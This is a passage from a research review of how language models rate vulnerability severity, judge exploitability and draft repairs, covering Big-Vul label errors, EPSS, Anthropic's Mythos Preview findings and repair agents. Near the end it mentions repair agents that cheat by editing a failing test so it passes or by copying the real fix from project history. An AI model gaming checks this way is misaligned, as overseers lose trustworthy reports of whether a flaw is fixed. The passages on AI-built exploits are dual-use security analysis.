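### Whether models specialised in code do better

Sultana and colleagues contradict themselves on how well code-specialised models handle complex tasks. They write in their abstract that these models excel on complex tasks without fine-tuning, but in their conclusion that general models often outperform them on these tasks.

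The results are mixed. On severity, the code model did better in three of the five pairs, both with and without examples. The average difference was under 0.03 in both cases and favored the code models in only one. On access complexity, the code model did better in three of the five pairs without examples and in all five with them, by 0.12 on average. Only this last result clearly supports the abstract. According to the text, all five code models also did better on severity with examples, but the paper's table shows that two of them did worse.

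The pairs are also poorly matched. Codestral has three times as many weights as Mistral, and DeepSeek R1 came out more than a year after the DeepSeek Coder model in the comparison. Differences in size, age and training could easily hide an effect of specialising in code.

### The earlier results of Yin and colleagues

Yin, Ni and Wang (2024), in *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*, had already found a large gain from fine-tuning 2023 models on Big-Vul. F1 for severity was between 0.23 and 0.31 with a few examples in the prompt, and between 0.53 and 0.81 after fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Coder did best, but CodeBERT, which has about a fiftieth as many weights, still reached 0.75. Bigger models didn't reliably do better with prompting either. CodeLlama's F1 was 0.31 with 7 billion weights and 0.27 with 34 billion.

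CodeLlama underrated one flaw, CVE-2011-2517, when given only the function. The flaw is a buffer overflow in the Linux kernel's wireless code, which accepted network names that were too long. The model first rated it Medium, then changed its rating to High, the published level, after the researchers added the project, file name, commit message and CVE description.

The description gave CodeLlama information about the impact that the function lacks, namely that local users could gain privileges, but no more of the surrounding code. The case is therefore little evidence of whether a model can work out severity by reading callers. Across all the models, accuracy ranged from 0.26 to 0.42 without the added information and from 0.27 to 0.56 with it, though StarCoder and Phi-2 got worse, perhaps because they handle long prompts badly.

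### Wrong labels in Big-Vul

Big-Vul covers 3,754 vulnerabilities from 348 open-source projects between 2002 and 2019. It labels a function as vulnerable if the commit that repaired a flaw changed that function. But programmers often change other functions in the same commit, for example to adjust how they call the repaired one or to tidy spacing.

Estimates of the damage depend on what counts as a correct label:

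- *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) accepted any function relevant to the reported flaw and found 54.3% of a sample correct.
- Risse and Böhme found that 61% of the vulnerable labels in their sample were wrong, according to the survey *Direction for Detection* (2024).
- *DiverseVul* (2023) required the whole flaw to be inside the one function, and only 25% of labels passed.

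The strictest test is the most relevant here, because a model that sees one function can't recognise a flaw spread over several.

In Big-Vul, a function mislabelled as vulnerable still gets the severity of its CVE record. If a commit repairs a High-severity overflow and also tidies a harmless function, the harmless function is rated High too. No model could infer that rating from the function's code, so these errors should lower the scores of a model that does analyse the code.

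Other features of the data can raise scores. Big-Vul has 10,900 functions labelled vulnerable, almost three per vulnerability, and those from the same vulnerability share a severity rating. Yin and colleagues split the data by function, so a model could have been trained on one function from a repair and tested on another. It might then have predicted the rating from familiar names and coding style alone. The data also contain exact or near copies, and *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports a duplicate rate of 12.7%.

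Yin and colleagues found a sign of such shortcuts in the related task of detecting vulnerable functions. When they removed leading and trailing spaces from each line, which don't affect how a C program runs, UniXcoder's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.26. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that detection scores also drop sharply on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset without the duplicates, and advises caution with numbers derived from Big-Vul.

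The data can be a poor fit for this task. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an industrial case study with Cisco, asked models for a CVSS score from Big-Vul snippets of 50 to 300 characters. GPT-4o mini did best, with a mean squared error of 3.08, compared with about 3.2 for always answering with the average score. CodeLlama 7B, which the researchers recommend for companies that can't send code to an outside service, had an error of around 7 in its better setups.

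The snippets came from a pool of about 61,000, nearly six times the number of functions that Big-Vul labels vulnerable. Most of the pool must therefore have been code that Big-Vul labels safe, with a severity score copied from a flaw elsewhere. The poor results may be due more to the snippets than to the models.

### Balanced classes and old labels

Sultana and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding examples from the larger ones. This stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the most common class, but it makes the mix of classes unlike that of the flaws a security team receives. In the Cisco study's pool, about 8% of snippets were Low, 57% Medium and 35% High.

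Suppose a model correctly rates 80% of the flaws in each class and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two classes. On balanced test data, 80% of its Low ratings are correct. With the mix of severities in the Cisco study, only about 40% would be correct, and more than a fifth of the flaws it rated Low would be High. A team that postponed everything rated Low would leave serious flaws unrepaired.

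Yin and colleagues asked for ratings on the three levels of the older CVSS version 2, and Sultana and colleagues used the same levels. Version 2 has no Critical level, so flaws scored 7.2 and 9.8 are both rated High. Three levels are easier to predict than four, but they don't separate the flaws a team would repair first from other High ones.

Access complexity doesn't correspond exactly to today's Attack Complexity either. Sultana and colleagues define Medium access complexity partly by the need to deceive a user, which CVSS version 3 covers under User Interaction.

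Even a label on the current scale may change later. *VulStamp* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites CVE-2021-45046, a flaw in the logging library Log4j whose score rose from 3.7 to 9.0 after reassessment. A dataset that kept the first score would train a model to rate a Critical flaw as Low.

### Testing on newer flaws

Shen and colleagues tested their system, VulStamp, more realistically. They used 6,769 vulnerabilities rated on four CVSS 3.0 severity levels, trained on those published up to August 17, 2022, and kept later ones for validation and testing. VulStamp first removes code unrelated to system calls and certain operations. GPT-3.5 then reads the function and writes a short report on how an attacker could exploit the flaw, what damage would follow and how far it would spread. This report replaces the missing description. A small model, trained with extra weight on the most severe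 flaws, uses the report and the remaining code to choose a severity level.

VulStamp's F1 was 37.1%, compared with 30.5% for the best earlier system. Without the generated report, F1 fell to 27.5%, so the report seems to help. But average recall was only 32.4%, and a program that always chose the same one of the four severity levels would get 25%.

UniXcoder's F1 varied widely across three of these studies. It was 0.75 in the test by Yin and colleagues, who split Big-Vul by function, and 0.30 in the test by Jiang and colleagues, who kept one function per vulnerability and let no CVE appear in both the training and test data. On the later flaws in VulStamp's test it was 0.16, with a recall of exactly 25%, which suggests that the model gave every flaw the same rating. The datasets and severity levels also differ, so the drop isn't due only to how the data was split. Even so, the high fine-tuned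 scores on Big-Vul, including those of Sultana and colleagues, probably overstate how well these models would rate new flaws.

### What larger models change

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in these studies. They can search a whole repository for callers and configuration files, so they should need less help from a specially built system such as CoSA. Agents can also test a flaw before rating it. Some information will still be missing, such as whether people usually build libsixel with its download feature.

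Model size alone may not be enough to make severity ratings accurate. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3 Coder, with 30 billion weights, got up to 34.5% of severity bands right, while the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 got at most 21.4%. Missing context caused the same difficulty for both, and 84 flaws are too few to rank the models precisely.

Big-Vul is also a less useful test for larger models, because they are more likely to have memorised its published scores. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues treat even their small models' results as an upper bound for this reason. A fair test of a 2026 model would need to use newer flaws and give the model the surrounding repository but no CVE description.

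## Judging exploitability and comparing ratings with experts'

A team that can repair only ten flaws this week wants to know how severe each flaw is, but also whether attackers are likely to use it and whether anyone has a working exploit.

The CVSS exploitability subscore doesn't measure whether attackers will target a flaw or whether anyone can write a working exploit for it. The file server's flaw has the maximum subscore, 3.89. It would keep that score even if attackers ignored the server and every attempt to write an exploit failed, perhaps because the operating system has its own protections against buffer overflows. The four labels that determine the subscore don't depend on who runs the program or what exploits exist.

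### Forecasting attacks

Each day, FIRST publishes Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores, which estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates each score from inputs that, according to Koscinski and colleagues, include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS labels, online mentions and any public exploit code. FIRST has published the general method but keeps the data and the model private. The score does not account for how much damage an attack would do or what defences a particular user has.

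Koscinski and colleagues checked the forecasts for all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers had used. They looked up each flaw's score at the start of every month until it entered the catalogue. Only 19.9% of the flaws ever reached a score of 0.5, and 8.3% reached 0.9. Another 22.4% had no score before they entered the catalogue. Excluding those, about 26% reached 0.5.

The researchers' conclusion that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation goes too far, because a good forecast of a rare event is usually a low number. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of attack and another 100 each have an 80% chance. Even if EPSS scored every flaw correctly, attackers would use about 200 of the low-scoring flaws and 80 of the high-scoring ones, so most of the attacked flaws would have had a score of 0.02. A fair test would also count how many of the flaws that attackers left alone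 got high scores. Still, a team that waits for a score above 0.5 before acting will be too late for most of the flaws in the catalogue.

### Four systems on the same 600 flaws

The same study compared EPSS with CVSS, CISA's decision tree and the Exploitability Index on flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Microsoft supplied the CVSS scores. A security team worked through the decision tree by hand and recorded three results for each flaw, assuming low, medium and high consequences for the organisation and the public. The Exploitability Index uses a neural network to estimate from a flaw's description how likely an exploit is, then adjusts the estimate for how often attackers have exploited the same product.

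The researchers sorted each system's scores into bands and measured how often two systems chose the same band, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of different systems.

The choice of bands explains part of this disagreement. EPSS probabilities are mostly very low, while more than half of the CVSS scores were 7.0 or higher, so the two could rarely fall in the same band even if they ranked the flaws in the same order. Comparing rankings avoids this problem, and the CVSS ranking showed weak to moderate agreement with those of both EPSS and the Exploitability Index. But only five flaws were in the top 100 in all four systems.

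Ties make some of these rankings hard to use. When the researchers listed the 20 flaws with the highest CVSS scores and included every flaw tied with the twentieth, the list grew to 198. A team that repaired every flaw in the three highest bands that contain any flaws would repair four under EPSS and more than half of the 600 under CVSS.

Attackers are known to have used 13 of the 600:

- CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7.0 or more, which is less impressive than it sounds because over half of all the flaws scored that high.
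- EPSS gave nine of them a probability below 0.1 and one a probability above 0.7. It had not yet scored the other three.
- CISA's decision tree put all 13 in its most urgent category when the team assumed high consequences. When the team assumed low consequences, five fell into the least urgent one. The tree isn't a forecast, because current exploitation is one of its inputs.

Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the scores. They suggest that a team interpret each score based on how important the affected machines are to its organisation.

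### Whether a published exploit works

None of the four systems tests whether an exploit works. CVSS 4.0 has a metric for how mature the available exploits are, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *AEAS* that published scores rarely include it. They manually examined more than 600 published exploit candidates for 47 vulnerabilities and found that only 51.4% achieved their intended effect. The others didn't work, were incomplete or only demonstrated the flaw.

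AEAS tries to predict whether an exploit works without running it. It takes in published exploit code for a vulnerability, along with documentation such as blog posts and instructions. It then uses a language model and fixed rules to assess whether each exploit is available, what it achieves and how much preparation it needs. AEAS turns these features into a score for each exploit and uses the scores to rank both the exploits and the vulnerabilities. Defenders can use the ranking to prioritize repairing vulnerabilities that have ready-made exploits, though attackers could use it too.

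The researchers ran AEAS on more than 5,000 vulnerabilities and checked samples of the results. They report a 100% success rate for its top three recommendations and a ranking of vulnerabilities that closely matched experts' rankings. If success means that at least one of the three exploits worked, picking three at random would succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.486³ ≈ 0.89), since 51.4% of candidates worked. This estimate assumes that working exploits are spread evenly across vulnerabilities.

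The surest way to find out whether a flaw is exploitable is to build an exploit and run it in a test environment, and models have become much better at this. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested models from their company, Anthropic, on patched flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so 181 times.

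Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared computer, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. This failure is weaker evidence about whether the flaw is exploitable than a success would have been, because a more skilled attacker or a later model might manage it.

Flaws can also be more dangerous together than apart, which rating each one separately would miss. The research group Epoch AI notes that the companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview combine low-severity flaws into a high-severity exploit.

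### Whether a flaw affects a particular product

A flaw in a shared software library may be harmless in a particular device that uses it, for example because the manufacturer switched off the vulnerable feature. The medical equipment maker Siemens Healthineers developed CVE-LLM to help judge whether a flaw affects a given device. The model learns from the company's past assessments of vulnerabilities in its own products. Given a new vulnerability and information about a device, including its existing security controls, it drafts an assessment that the company's security experts can then review.

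Another manufacturer would probably have to train such a model on its own records, because the right answer depends on how each company configures its devices. The model may also repeat errors in the past assessments.

### The 198 reviewed reports

Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview comes close to a fair test of how well a current model rates severity. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment. It read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report with a proof of concept. Nobody had published the flaws, so the model can't have memorised their ratings. The researchers then had the model recheck each report to filter out trivial problems.

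Anthropic paid security contractors to check vulnerability reports before sending them to the maintainers of open-source projects. The contractors chose the same severity level as the model in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings turned out the same way, the model would have found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

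Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 reviews. The sample size is not a serious weakness. If the 198 had been chosen at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the sample was not random. This matters less for a claim about severe flaws than for one about all flaws, but the model may still have rated the worst flaws more accurately than borderline ones.

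In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the 89% agreement figure impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic had not published how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. If many of the unreviewed findings were false alarms, the number of severe flaws would be much lower than that figure suggests.

### A larger check in May

Six weeks later, Anthropic published *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for finding flaws in widely used software. The update's figures partly answer both objections. By then, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, including 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) that they also rated high or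 critical.

So false alarms were fairly rare among the findings that people checked, but the model's severity ratings matched reviewers' less often than the April sample had suggested. Reviewers lowered 493 of the 1,587 real flaws to medium or low, so their ratings exactly matched the model's for at most 69% of the real flaws, well below 89%.

The claim of thousands of severe flaws still looks sound. Applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 severe findings gives about 3,900 that are real and high or critical, as Anthropic calculated. This assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. The update doesn't test the claim of more than a thousand critical flaws, because it counts high and critical flaws together.

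Most findings, across all severities, remain unchecked. In May, no one outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 findings, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By November 2, the total had grown to 37,966, including findings from other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, or 17%. Anthropic says the shortage of human reviewers limits how fast findings can be reviewed.

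### Claude's ratings against those of outside firms

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report, with severity ratings from up to three sources: Claude, an outside firm and the project's maintainers. Claude's rating is the one it gave before any outside review, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). As of November 2, 2026, both Claude and an outside firm had rated 1,868 of the findings.

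| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The two ratings match exactly for 88.0% of findings and are within one level for 97.9%, almost the same as in the April sample. The second figure means very little, because the firms rated so few flaws Low that a program that called everything High would have been within one level for 97.1% of findings. That program would have matched the firms exactly for only 65.4%, so Claude's exact agreement reflects some judgement. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

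Claude was least reliable at the top of the scale. Of the 302 findings it rated Critical, the firms kept that rating for 170 (56%) and lowered most of the others to High. But those 170 were among only 189 flaws that the firms rated Critical, so a team that started with Claude's Critical findings would find most of the worst flaws, along with many less urgent ones. When the ratings differed, Claude's was higher three times out of four.

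The table probably overstates the agreement, because it leaves out many known disagreements. By May, reviewers had already lowered 493 of Claude's High and Critical ratings to Medium or Low, but the November table contains only 57 such cases. Anthropic reports the most severe confirmed flaws first, so downgraded ones are less likely to reach the ledger. Some of the gap may have other causes. For example, firms can revise their ratings, and Anthropic itself assessed a few of the findings in the May figures.

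Claude's rating may also have influenced the reviewers if they saw it before choosing their own. A cleaner test would hide Claude's rating and draw findings at random from all four levels.

### Why maintainers give lower ratings

Maintainers disagree with Claude's ratings far more than the firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared maintainers' ratings with Claude's for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Of the findings in the ledger that both had rated by September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

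Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgement and might do better with a prompt from a specialist in severity ratings. Outsiders can't check this because the ledger omits the CVSS labels behind each rating. Garrity (2026) had already complained about the missing labels in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Without them, no one can tell whether Claude tends to misjudge the access an attacker needs, the damage or something else, or even whether all three raters used the same scale.

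According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers often apply severity rules specific to their project, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. Anthropic says the outside firms tend to give lower ratings than Claude because they take this context into account. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, the company says it generally accepts the maintainer's view.

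This explanation is plausible. For example, a project may treat a crash as an ordinary bug if only a trusted administrator can cause it. An easy test would be to give the model each project's severity rules and see whether the gap shrinks.

The maintainers' ratings aren't a perfect standard either, since maintainers may share the bias that NIST officials suspect in vendors. They have also rated only some of the findings, usually by publishing a security advisory, and the findings they rated may not be typical.

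### What counts as a real flaw

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's figures for false alarms. By November, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites the results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. The other nine were awaiting assessment.

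The two results are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic counts a finding as real if a firm confirms the bug, even if it was already reported or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it lies outside the threats they plan for. Maintainers could reject the same report as not a security problem. The curl reports also cover only one project and came through OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced in October. According to VulnCheck, OSS Scanner leaves the checking to the maintainers.

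VulnCheck adds that it knows of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities whose public records credit Anthropic. One was in the publishing platform Ghost, and the ledger lists it as critical. The low number of attacks doesn't show that the severity ratings were too high, because severity ratings aren't meant to predict attacks and many of these records are only a few months old.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that the criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading of the figures. Cornelißen also notes that the ledger covers only open-source software. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly repairs it, outsiders can't compare Claude's rating with anyone else's.

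### Different ratings from the same prompt

A model's ratings can also vary between runs. Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, tested Mythos Preview for a month with 11 security experts. In *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, Tenable reports that the same prompt on the same code produced different numbers of findings and different severity rankings, with as much as 30% variation between runs.

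Tenable doesn't explain how it calculated the 30% or how much of it came from severity alone, and a run that finds extra flaws will change the ranking even if every rating stays the same. Tenable also has a commercial interest in the result, because it argues that conventional scanners, which give the same output every time, should remain the core of a security programme. Still, we should expect some variation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and an agent may explore different parts of a program each time.

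People are inconsistent too, as the repeat survey by Wunder and colleagues showed. A team can quickly measure a model's inconsistency by having it rate the same flaw several times in one afternoon, then send a person the cases where the ratings differ. But repeated runs over a whole codebase would be expensive. One Tenable analyst used $41,700 worth of tokens in a month.

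## Drafting repair suggestions and patches

Once a team has chosen which flaw to repair first, a language model can write a repair suggestion, which explains in words how to fix the flaw, or write the patch itself. For the file server, a suggestion might be, "Before copying a message, check that it fits in the block of memory, and reject it if it doesn't." The patch would be the few lines of C that carry out the check.

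*VulAdvisor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a patch and a suggestion with CVE-2021-4083, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The patch adds four lines to one function. The suggestion is to compare the results of two lookup functions and, if they differ, to release the file and try again. It also explains that this stops the kernel from using memory it has already freed.

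A suggestion is mainly for the developer who will write and maintain the fix, though a patch-writing program can also take it as extra input. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which developers preferred to write patches themselves because they didn't trust automatically generated ones. A maintainer with many reports and little time benefits more from a finished patch, which they can review and test instead of writing one from scratch.

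Mistakes in a patch are probably more dangerous than mistakes in written advice. A developer who follows bad advice may notice the problem while writing the code, but a plausible bad patch can go straight into the program and leave the flaw in place while everyone believes it is fixed.

### Learning from flawed and fixed functions

Early systems treated repair as translation from a flawed function to fixed code. VRepair, from 2021, had few known vulnerability fixes to learn from, so its developers trained it first on ordinary bug fixes and then on a much smaller set of vulnerability fixes. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) count more than 530,000 examples in the bug-fix set.

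*VulRepair* (Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) started instead from CodeT5, a model already trained on 8.35 million functions in eight programming languages. A fix sometimes needs a new name, but VRepair could only copy unusual names from the flawed function. VulRepair splits names into pieces, such as IsValidSize into IsValid and Size, and can join pieces into new ones.

VulRepair's output exactly matched the developers' fix for 745 of 1,706 test functions (44%), compared with 23% for VRepair. Exact match is a strict measure, because a correct patch that uses a different variable name counts as a failure. But the task was easier than real repair, since the input included the CWE type and marked the lines to change.

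VulRepair's test set also overlapped with its training data. After removing duplicates within each set, Yadav and Wilson found that 796 of the remaining 1,615 test examples were in the training data. Accuracy fell to 13% when they removed the shared examples from the test set, and to 9% when they removed them from the training data instead. To reach 44% overall, the model must have reproduced roughly three-quarters of the fixes for the shared examples.

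Later systems gave the model more information. VulMaster adds the code's grammatical structure and knowledge about its CWE type, and it reads long functions in pieces. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GPT-4o on 2,142 test functions in seven languages. VulMaster produced an exact match for 28.94% of them, and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning and with worked examples in the prompt, did so for 28.71%, about five functions fewer. GPT-4o did better on TypeScript, a language missing from the training data. When GPT-4o failed, the main difficulty was finding the faulty code.

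### How VulAdvisor got its training data

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could give advice on fixing a flawed function, but nobody had a large collection of such functions with good advice attached. Developers' notes on their own patches weren't good enough, because earlier studies had found nearly 66% of these notes uninformative. Asking GPT-3.5 how to fix each function didn't work either, because it tended to list general good practices that had little to do with the flaw.

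The researchers collected patches for C and C++ vulnerabilities published up to 2023, gave them to GPT-3.5 and asked it to summarise how each patch fixed the flaw. A simple rewriting step then turned summaries such as "The vulnerability was fixed by adding a check" into suggestions such as "Add a check". The researchers discarded duplicates, functions shorter than five lines and changes that affected only comments. This left 18,517 flawed functions, each with a suggested repair. Using GPT-3.5 cost about $36.

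Two of the researchers rated a random sample of 384 suggestions and judged 372 good or excellent. They considered whether each suggestion identified the faulty code, offered practical steps and explained the reason where necessary. But a good summary of a patch can still be attached to the wrong function, because the dataset seems to include every sufficiently long function that a vulnerability's patch changed. Harmless functions got into Big-Vul the same way.

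### Two changes to the training

The researchers then fine-tuned a version of CodeT5 with about 220 million weights to produce each suggestion from the flawed function alone. They made two changes to the usual training.

The first change makes the model concentrate on names that are distinctive of the function. As a language model reads and writes, it calculates how much weight to give each part of the text, a mechanism known as attention. VulAdvisor gives extra weight to names that are frequent in this function but rare in others:

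Extra weight = (share of the function's tokens that are this name) × log(number of functions ÷ number of functions that contain the name)

In the Linux example, the unusual name get_file_rcu_many gets 0.759, while rcu_read_unlock, which many kernel functions use, gets 0.147. Without this change, the fine-tuned model sometimes recommended altering code that the function didn't contain. In one case it referred to a nonexistent vpx_memcpy call, which the change corrected to vpx_memalign.

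The second change makes some words of the suggestion count more than others. During training, the model gets a penalty for each word it predicts badly, and normally every word counts equally. But a developer can do without "the" more easily than without "add" or "check". A program therefore marks the verbs in each suggestion, along with their objects, and the training adds a further penalty for those words:

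Total penalty = 0.9 × penalty for all words + 0.1 × penalty for verbs and their objects

If both penalties are plain sums, a verb counts as 1.0 and an ordinary word as 0.9, so verbs get only about 11% more weight.

Both changes helped a little. The average overlap between the actions in the model's suggestions and those in the references rose from 11.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 12.5%, and BLEU and BERTScore rose slightly. Most of VulAdvisor's advantage over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from fine-tuning on the 18,517 examples, which also trained it to write in the style of the references.

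Six doctoral students with experience in software security rated how similar 100 of the suggestions were to the references, from 1 (not at all similar) to 7 (exactly the same meaning). VulAdvisor averaged 4.5, and ChatGPT, given only the function, averaged 2.16. But 14 of VulAdvisor's suggestions scored 1 or 2.

One of VulAdvisor's failures involved a buffer overflow. The function already had a variable for the highest valid position in a table but calculated it wrongly. The real patch corrected the calculation and a comparison that was off by one. VulAdvisor's suggestion included the right variable and a description of the danger, but it recommended adding the variable as if it didn't exist and calculating it from the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model needed definitions from outside the function.

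### Suggestions as input for a patch writer

The researchers also tested whether the suggestions could help VulRepair write patches. Given only the flawed function, VulRepair matched the real patch in 9.9% of cases. Adding VulAdvisor's suggestions raised this to 15.0%. Adding the suggestions that GPT-3.5 had written from the real patch raised it to 22.8%.

The 9.9% starting point is far below the 44% that Fu and colleagues reported, probably because Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates and didn't mark the faulty lines.

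VulAdvisor therefore delivered about 40% of the improvement that near-perfect advice would have brought. Such advice isn't available for a new flaw, because it comes from the patch that VulRepair is meant to produce. Even with the real patch described in words in its input, VulRepair failed to reproduce it more than three-quarters of the time. Some of those outputs may have been correct patches written differently, but a model this small probably also had trouble turning good advice into code.

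### The trial with six developers

Zhang and colleagues then recruited six experienced developers from a security company and split them into two groups, only one of which had VulAdvisor's suggestions. Each group had two days to repair as many of the same 100 flawed functions as it could.

| | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Functions attempted | 92 | 37 |
| Functions repaired correctly | 20 | 7 |
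| Success rate per function attempted | 22% | 19% |
| Average time per correct repair | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |

The group with suggestions repaired almost three times as many functions, mainly because it attempted far more. Its success rate per attempt was barely higher. It also submitted nothing but wrong patches for 72 functions, compared with 30 for the other group. In a real project, someone would have to find and reject those patches.

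The suggestions might have helped even though the success rates were similar. Developers with suggestions tried nearly every function, while those without may have skipped the ones they found hardest, so the functions attempted with suggestions could have been harder on average. The difference in time is also hard to interpret, because each group's average covers only the functions it repaired. With so few developers, one unusually quick or careful person could account for much of the result.

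The trial also compared giving developers suggestions with giving them no help, so it can't show whether they would have done better with a ready-made patch, which most current tools provide.

### Adding past fixes to the prompt

Developers can also improve a model's advice without training it by using retrieval, which searches a database for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Amoah and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Recommendation of Software Vulnerability Repair Based on Metadata Retrieval*, built such a database from 294 CWE types and 10,000 CVE samples and tested four ways of searching it. The best method first filters the entries by details such as CWE type, then ranks the remaining ones by how similar they are in meaning to the query. A model such as GPT-4o uses the results to recommend a repair and explain it, and can then generate the fixed code from that recommendation.

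The system's input includes the flaw's CWE and CVE information, so it suits published vulnerabilities better than ones a company has just found. A team can keep the system current by adding new vulnerabilities to the database.

In *Adapting LLM to Generate Vulnerability Descriptions and Repair Suggestions*, Tao, Ke and colleagues (2025) combined retrieval with stepwise reasoning, asking the model to work through the problem before answering. For the file server, the model might find where the message's length should matter, explain what happens when the message is too long, and then recommend a check. Across five models, the combination gave leading results on several measures.

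However, these results come from tests on Big-Vul, so its wrong labels and near copies affect them too. If the database contains a copy of a test function and its fix, retrieval can give the model the answer.

### Agents that edit and test a whole project

The methods described so far work mainly from a piece of code and any accompanying text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. It can look up the definition that VulAdvisor was missing and check whether its patch works.

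*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a typical design. If the researchers applied it to the file server, the repair would go roughly like this:

1. The agent receives a report of the crash and the code of the 20 functions that an earlier stage ranked as most relevant.
2. It searches the project to find out why the overflow happens, then edits a fresh copy of the code.
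3. A checking program compiles the edited server with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs.
4. The checking program reruns the original proof of concept, which should no longer crash the server.
5. It then runs the project's existing tests to see whether ordinary features still work.

If any check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again, for up to 150 turns. It stops at the first patch that passes all three checks.

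Early repair agents were mostly built to fix ordinary bugs, and *AgenticRepair* (2026) cites evidence that general-purpose agents struggle with vulnerabilities. A memory error may cause a crash far from the faulty line, or only on certain inputs, so the agent needs more than a bug report and a test suite.

Several groups are trying to supply what is missing. *MemRepair* (2026) stores earlier fixes, along with records of how failed patches became successful ones, for an agent to reuse. In *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a language model first extracts lessons from old flaws and their patches. An agent then investigates the new flaw, and the system retrieves lessons that fit the agent's diagnosis.

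An agent can also misunderstand the flaw at the start and then write a neat patch for the wrong problem. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has several agents gather evidence about the flaw and check that it is consistent before any agent writes a patch. The paper reports average improvements of 16% and 40% over earlier agents on two sets of test problems.

Agents with this much freedom can also cheat by editing a failing test so that it passes, or by looking through the project's history for the real fix. *Vul4Py* (2026) compared six repair methods and forbade its three agents to do either. A new flaw has no existing fix to find, but a company that uses an agent to repair it still needs to protect its tests.

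### Repair tools from the AI companies

Google's repair agent, CodeMender, began as a research project in October 2025. By the time Google turned it into a product, open-source projects had adopted 72 of its fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) announced the product in July in *Now in preview*. CodeMender scans a customer's code, confirms suspected flaws by testing them in an isolated environment, then writes and tests a patch. It also uses a language model to judge whether the patch would disrupt the program's existing functions. Developers must approve each patch before it enters the code.

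According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, customers can also give CodeMender background about their application and the attacks they are worried about, and import flaws that other scanners have found. This extra information could help with VulAdvisor's problem that the function alone didn't contain enough information.

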